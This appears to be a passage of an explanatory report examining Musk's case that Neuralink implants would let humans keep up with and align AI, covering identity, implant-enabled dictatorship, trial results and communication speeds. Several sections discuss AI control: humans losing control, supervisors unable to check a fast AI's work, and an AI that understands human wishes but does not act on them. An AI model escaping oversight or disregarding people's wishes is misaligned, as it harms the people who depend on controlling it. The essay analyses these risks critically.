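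Others have found the idea attractive. The software consultancy AE originally planned to put its profits into brain interfaces, partly to make people intelligent and wise enough to solve alignment, and later took up alignment work itself. Scientific American's *Do We Need Brain Implants to Keep Up with Robots?* reports that Koch, despite his doubts about regulators, has argued that people will need implants to keep up with AI. niplav's worry also applies here: many of the people building dangerous AI are already extremely intelligent, so extra intelligence without better judgement may just help them build it faster.

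### Would the person survive?

Susan Schneider, a philosopher then at the University of Connecticut, raises a problem that would remain even if the AI were perfectly safe. In *Would You Survive a Merger with AI?* (Nautilus, 2019), an extract from her book *Artificial You*, she wonders whether Musk has considered what a merger would do to the person who undergoes it. If microchips cannot be conscious, replacing the parts of the brain that produce consciousness would leave a body that acts as before but experiences nothing. Even if microchips can be conscious, enough alterations might replace the original person with someone else.

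How much of a brain can be replaced with silicon before the person is lost depends on what a person is. Those who identify a person with the living brain will say that replacing it is fatal. Those who identify a person with a pattern of memories and ways of thinking will say that the person survives as long as the pattern continues. Some philosophers deny that there is a self at all, so in their view there is nobody to lose.

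Ray Kurzweil, Bostrom and many other transhumanists, who hope to overcome human limits through technology, hold a version of the pattern view. Schneider tests it on Jake Sullivan, the hero of Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan*, who has an inoperable brain tumour and pays a company to copy his mind into an android. The copying succeeds, but Jake is still alive and still dying. The pattern view implies that he and the android are one person because they share a pattern, but they are plainly two people. Schneider infers that a person must also follow a continuous path through space and time. The android does not continue Jake's path, so it is a new person.

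This is a good argument against uploading, but Neuralink does not copy anybody. Its patients keep their original brains, and there is no duplicate who could also claim to be them. Schneider's example in *The Future of the Mind* fits implants better. She imagines a person who gets one chip to improve working memory, another years later to connect to the internet, and then more and more, and she asks at what point the result would no longer be the same person.

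A defender of Musk can reply that everyone survives drastic change when it is slow, since few adults have much in common with their four-year-old selves. An implant that adds to the brain and removes nothing should also satisfy those who identify the person with the brain. This answer seems sufficient for a modest device, but it is less convincing for the tertiary layer, where an AI might do nearly all of the thinking and the original brain only a small, slow part. When Musk assures people that the AI would be "you", he assumes what Schneider disputes.

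### Implants and lasting dictatorship

Musk also promised that widespread implants would keep power from concentrating. In a paper that first appeared as an Effective Altruism Forum essay in August 2020, Jack Rafferty (2021) argues that they could do the opposite and make a totalitarian state permanent. Ordinary surveillance cannot detect a citizen who obeys in public and dissents in private. An implant that reads the brain might detect that dissent, and one that writes to the brain could be used to punish or prevent disloyal thoughts. Democracies could still collapse into dictatorships, and those dictatorships would then last indefinitely.

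The forum essay estimates this risk by multiplying five guesses about the next hundred years: that the technology arrives and spreads (70%), that some state uses it to control its people (30%), that such regimes take over the world (5%), that they reach everyone (90%) and that they last indefinitely (90%). The product is about 0.85%. The economist Bryan Caplan's estimate for lasting global totalitarianism works out to about 0.5% per century. The 5% guess for world takeover has very little support, and lowering it to 0.5% would bring the whole estimate below 0.1%, so the estimate is more useful as a reason to investigate the danger than as a measure of it.

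The mechanism is harder to dismiss, because it needs the same product as Musk's plan, an affordable implant that both reads from and writes to the brain and is used by a large share of the population. Musk focuses on how many people have the implant, while Rafferty asks who controls its software. A government that could seize control of that software would have power over every user at once. Even without a tyrant, billions of human–AI pairs might be less independent than Musk supposes. *Ethical considerations for the use of brain–computer interfaces for cognitive enhancement* (2024) lists the standardisation of thought among the problems with such implants, and people who rely on the same few AI systems could easily come to think alike.

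Rafferty may overrate the importance of obedient citizens. According to 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, Caplan finds that past totalitarian regimes ended because foreign powers defeated them or because a new leader relaxed the system. Implants in the general population would have prevented neither. Rafferty expects nuclear weapons to deter invaders and suggests that a dictator might have his heirs altered too, but the ruling family would then have to accept the device it had imposed on everyone else.

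## Implants in people and Musk's revised argument, 2024 to 2026

Neuralink first implanted its device in a person on 28 January 2024. The patient, Noland Arbaugh, had been paralysed from the neck down since an accident at a lake in 2016, and he operated a screen with a stick held in his mouth. In *The Merge*, the journalist Ashlee Vance describes how a surgeon in Phoenix removed a circular piece of Arbaugh's skull so that Neuralink's robot could sew threads carrying electrodes into his motor cortex.

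Vance writes that Arbaugh would have AI "fused right into his brain", which overstates what the implant does. The implant reads his attempts to move, and software turns them into cursor movements. If he uses a chatbot, he does so through a screen, like everyone else.

### How fast the implants are

In the weeks after the operation, some of the threads pulled out of Arbaugh's brain, and his scores fell. Neuralink made up the loss by changing the software, and he eventually reached 9.51 bits per second on the grid test. Musk said in August 2024, in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk*, that Arbaugh had doubled the previous record with only 10 to 15% of his electrodes working. The second participant had about 400 working electrodes, roughly three times as many.

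At the time, Musk hoped to have ten participants by the end of the year. Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) puts the number at 21 in January 2026, and Neuralink reported more than 30 that November. Seven participants are British, and all seven find it very hard or impossible to use a computer, phone or tablet by hand, according to the NIHR UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *Seven patients now participating in Neuralink trial*. One participant passed 10 bits per second in his first week, about as fast as able-bodied people using a mouse.

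The record in October 2026 was 11.32 bits per second, again from a single participant. Antipov (2026), in *Рекорд мозга. Neuralink заявила*, explains that Neuralink had trained a model on more than 50,000 hours of brain recordings from its trials. The signals from individual neurons drift, so a decoder makes more mistakes within days and the user has to recalibrate it. The new model finds patterns that stay stable. With it, some decoders lasted weeks instead of days, and some users went from ten minutes of calibration a day to about ten minutes a week. This probably matters more to patients than the record. Antipov also warns that laboratories use different tasks and scoring methods, which makes comparisons between them unreliable.

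Musk had told Fridman that more electrodes and better signal processing would beat the old record "by orders of magnitude". The increase from 9.51 to 11.32 bits per second is 19%. Musk suggested 100 or 1,000 bits per second as the next stages, and perhaps a megabit (a million bits) per second within five years. The speed would have to double about every two months to get there from 11.32 by August 2029.

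In fairness to Musk, the grid test could never show such a gain. On a grid of 900 squares, 11.32 bits per second is a little over one net correct selection a second. Reaching 100 bits per second would take ten selections a second, and people need about a fifth of a second to react to a newly lit square. The test can show an implant catching up with a healthy hand, as Neuralink's now has, but not whether the brain has more to send than the hand can express.

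Speech is a better test of communication. In October 2026 Neuralink released the first results of its VOICE trial. The implant records brain activity related to speaking while the participant tries to talk, and software converts it into words. One participant with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that gradually destroys control of the muscles, reached 75 words a minute in the first week. The software chose from a vocabulary of 125,000 words and got 5.8% of words wrong. The trial is meant to include about six people and mainly aims to count harm from the device or the surgery over twelve months, according to *马斯克旗下脑机公司Neuralink新突破* (2026), on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网.

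Seventy-five words a minute is 7.5 bits per second before any deduction for errors, assuming six characters a word, including the space, and about one bit a character. On the same assumptions, ordinary speech at 160 words a minute is 16 bits per second, or 13 at five characters a word. The implant therefore lets someone who cannot speak communicate at about half the speed of ordinary speech.

University teams had already approached or passed this speed. 江流川 (2026), in *让渐冻症患者开口的马斯克，还不是第一名* (roughly, "Musk, who gets ALS patients talking, is not yet number one"), compares the result with two from 2023. A Stanford team reached 62 words a minute, with 23.8% of words wrong on a vocabulary of the same size, and a team at the University of California, San Francisco reached 78. Neuralink's error rate is much lower than Stanford's, but the company has not said whether 75 was a peak or an average,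 or whether the participant was reading set sentences. 江流川 is more impressed by a University of California, Davis patient who had used a speech implant at home for more than 3,800 hours over 19 months, producing over 180,000 sentences.

All of Neuralink's results are close to the 10 bits per second that Zheng and Meister predicted for Musk's own brain. They support that estimate only weakly, because both kinds of implant decode attempted movements, one of the arm and hand and the other of the mouth. The results therefore cannot test Jiang's suggestion that plans or meanings might flow faster, and they provide no evidence for it.

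### The forecast of 2017

In 2017 Musk expected people without disabilities to be able to use a brain interface between 2025 and 2027. In September 2026, Neuralink's *Clinical Trials* listed two active trials, one for people with quadriplegia and one for people with severe speech impairments. Neither accepted healthy volunteers. Current Affairs' *Don’t Let Elon Musk Implant a Device in Your Skull* reports that Neuralink wants to expand its market beyond patients. Still, with a year left, Musk's forecast looks very likely to fail.

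The medical forecast has already failed. Musk had hoped to have a product on the market by about 2021, but the implant is still experimental. Silverman reports in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that in November 2026 the FDA allowed Neuralink to begin LINK, its first pivotal trial, the late-stage kind that a company needs before it can seek permission to sell a device. Even a successful trial would not guarantee approval.

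Musk has also become more cautious about healthy users. He told Fridman that Neuralink could consider "augmentation" once thousands of people had used the device for years at minimal risk. By November 2026 the company had just over 30 participants, and the first had received his implant less than three years earlier.

But Musk described a quicker route in the same conversation. Neuralink would aim to give paralysed patients a faster connection than healthy people have, because "While we're in there, why not?" This avoids much of the regulatory problem that Shepard and Koch raised, since the patient already has a medical reason to accept the operation. It would also test whether a faster connection changes anything, though it would not produce the billions of human–AI pairs that his argument about power depends on.

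Progress on writing to the brain has been slower still, and no Neuralink trial in people yet involves it. Blindsight, the company's first device designed to do this, would stimulate the visual cortex so that blind people could see. In September 2026 Neuralink still listed the Blindsight trial as upcoming, but it had put a visual implant into a blind cat called Kaya.

Musk expects the picture to be coarse at first. He told Fridman that adjusting the electric field between electrodes might let 10,000 of them produce the equivalent of a million pixels or more, and that users might one day see in ultraviolet or radar. That depends on controlling which cells respond, and Sabes had explained in 2017 that an electrode tends to stimulate a jumble of them. Until somebody solves this, Musk's two-way link can only read from the brain, which is easier than writing to it.

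### The argument in 2024

Musk told Fridman that August that Neuralink's long-term aim was still symbiosis, achieved by increasing the bandwidth between people and AI. If an AI communicates at terabits per second and a person at bits per second, he said, "it's like talking to a tree". Even in "the most benign scenario", he said, the AI would get bored waiting for people to produce a few words.

He supported this with a calculation. A day has 86,400 seconds, and nobody communicates 86,400 tokens (words or pieces of words) in a day, so he concluded that the average person's output is less than one bit per second. The reasoning is loose because a token usually carries more than one bit, but the answer is about right. At six bits a word, a person would have to speak 14,400 words a day to average one bit per second.

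However, the figure does not help his case. People who can speak at 13 bits per second or more but average about one leave that capacity unused for most of the day. If slow speech were what kept them from telling machines what they want, one would expect them to talk to their machines almost constantly. Musk could reply that slow speech causes some of the silence, because people don't attempt to say things that would take too long, like describing his bouquet of flowers. That may explain some of the silence, but it is hard to believe that it explains most of it.

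Musk made two other points in the interview that weaken the case for bandwidth. He granted that squeezing thoughts into words may be useful because it forces people to work out what matters most, and he thought a faster link would probably make people "far more verbose". He compared this to computer memory. His first computer had 8 kilobytes and he thought about every byte, whereas a modern phone app that only displays "Hello world" takes up several megabytes, most of it "fluff". He said people still prefer the computer with more memory. But if most of the extra bits sent over a faster link are fluff, an AI that receives them learns little more about what anyone wants.

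Musk also called memes a kind of data compression. A listener who already knows the idea needs little new information to understand a great deal. Similarly, an AI that knows its user well could get more from a short sentence than a stranger could from a long one, which would improve communication without surgery.

Fridman then asked what use a superintelligent species would have for humans. Musk suggested that humans might be a "source of will". He repeated his comparison with the cortex and the limbic system, and added that phones and computers already do much to satisfy limbic desires. Fridman objected that human will includes more than appetite, such as the wish to relieve suffering. Musk answered that not everybody has that wish, and that the desire for power is probably limbic too.

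In 2019 Musk used the comparison to explain why a more intelligent AI might stay under human direction. In 2024 he said that "in a benign scenario" the AI might simply be trying to make the human limbic system happy. This later version assumes the AI will behave well and explains what purpose people would still serve, so it supports his claim about relevance but adds no support for his claim about safety.

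Musk still argued on safety grounds that faster communication would help people align AI with the collective human will. Aligning AI with a collective will is difficult because people want incompatible things, a problem the 2017 version avoided by pairing each person with an AI. A faster link would convey each person's wishes in more detail, but somebody would still have to decide whose wishes count when they conflict.

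### From control to values

In an interview in early 2026, Musk doubted that people could keep control of AI at all and looked instead to the AI's values for human safety. This gives up the most ambitious part of his original argument, that a fast enough connection would keep the AI tied to human wishes.

It also brings Musk close to niplav's view that alignment has to come before merging with a powerful maximiser can help.

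xAI, the AI company Musk founded in 2023 and the maker of the chatbot Grok, has taken over the task of supplying those values. He told Fridman that its mission is to understand the universe, a goal he shares and hopes AI will share. He wants its systems to be "truth-seeking", and he has argued since the company's launch that an AI curious about the universe would keep people around because they are interesting.

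Musk's hope depends on an AI caring about people, which neither curiosity nor a love of truth guarantees. Truthfulness would be useful, because people could ask an honest AI what it was planning and believe the answer. But an AI could fully understand what people want, as one more truth about the universe, and have no inclination to provide it. Curiosity is a much weaker protection, since biologists find mice interesting and still sometimes harm them in experiments.

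By October 2026 Musk was calling humanity a "biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer's main software and then has nothing left to do. This is a bleaker role than "source of will", which implies that people would still have a purpose once the machine was running.

In a September 2026 interview with the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV, Musk still held that faster communication would improve alignment. His arguments about values and bandwidth can fit together if good values would lead an AI to help and a fast link would only let people tell it how. On this reading, an implant would be a convenience for people who already have a friendly AI, not a defence against a hostile one, and its usefulness would depend on how much they need to tell the AI.

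### A ten-millionfold gap

Musk's own figures in the CCTV interview were 100 bits per second for people and a trillion for computers. The figure for people is about ten times Zheng and Meister's, so it favours him. Dividing the computer's rate by the person's gives the gap:

| Rate of the human link | Bits per second | How many times faster the computer is |
|---|---|---|
| Musk's 2026 figure for people | 100 | 10 billion |
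| The same, made a thousand times faster | 100,000 | 10 million |
| Musk's 2024 forecast for about 2029 | 1,000,000 | 1 million |
| All the raw data from Neuralink's first human implant | 200,000,000 | 5,000 |

At 100 bits per second, a person would need about 317 years to send what the computer sends in one second. With a link a thousand times faster, it would take nearly four months. If the danger is that an AI loses patience with slow people, cutting the wait to four months would do little to reduce it. Even at the rate in the last row, which includes every bit the electrodes collect, meaningful or not, the person would be thousands of times slower than the computer.

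But a person may not need to match a computer's speed to direct it. Choosing one plan out of a million takes about 20 bits, or two seconds at 10 bits per second, and an order to stop takes one bit. Musk's favourite comparison, with the limbic system and the cortex, supports this, because hunger is a very simple signal that gets the cortex to plan a whole dinner. If the limbic system does control the cortex, it does so because the cortex responds to its signals, and a faster signal would add little.

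Musk has a better case when it comes to checking an AI's work, which is more demanding than giving it instructions. A supervisor has to take in what a fast system has done, and that may be far more than anyone can read. The AI could summarize its work, but the supervisor would then have to trust the summary. As niplav suggested, a faster route into the brain might help, if the person could absorb the information. But Neuralink's human implants so far only help people give instructions, which already takes very few bits, and the supervisor still has to read the results on a screen.

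OpenAI and Sam Altman, who interviewed Musk about neural lace in 2016, have backed Merge Labs, a rival developer of brain interfaces. Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take* reports that Merge Labs' founders hope to connect with many more neurons than existing devices can, using much less invasive hardware.
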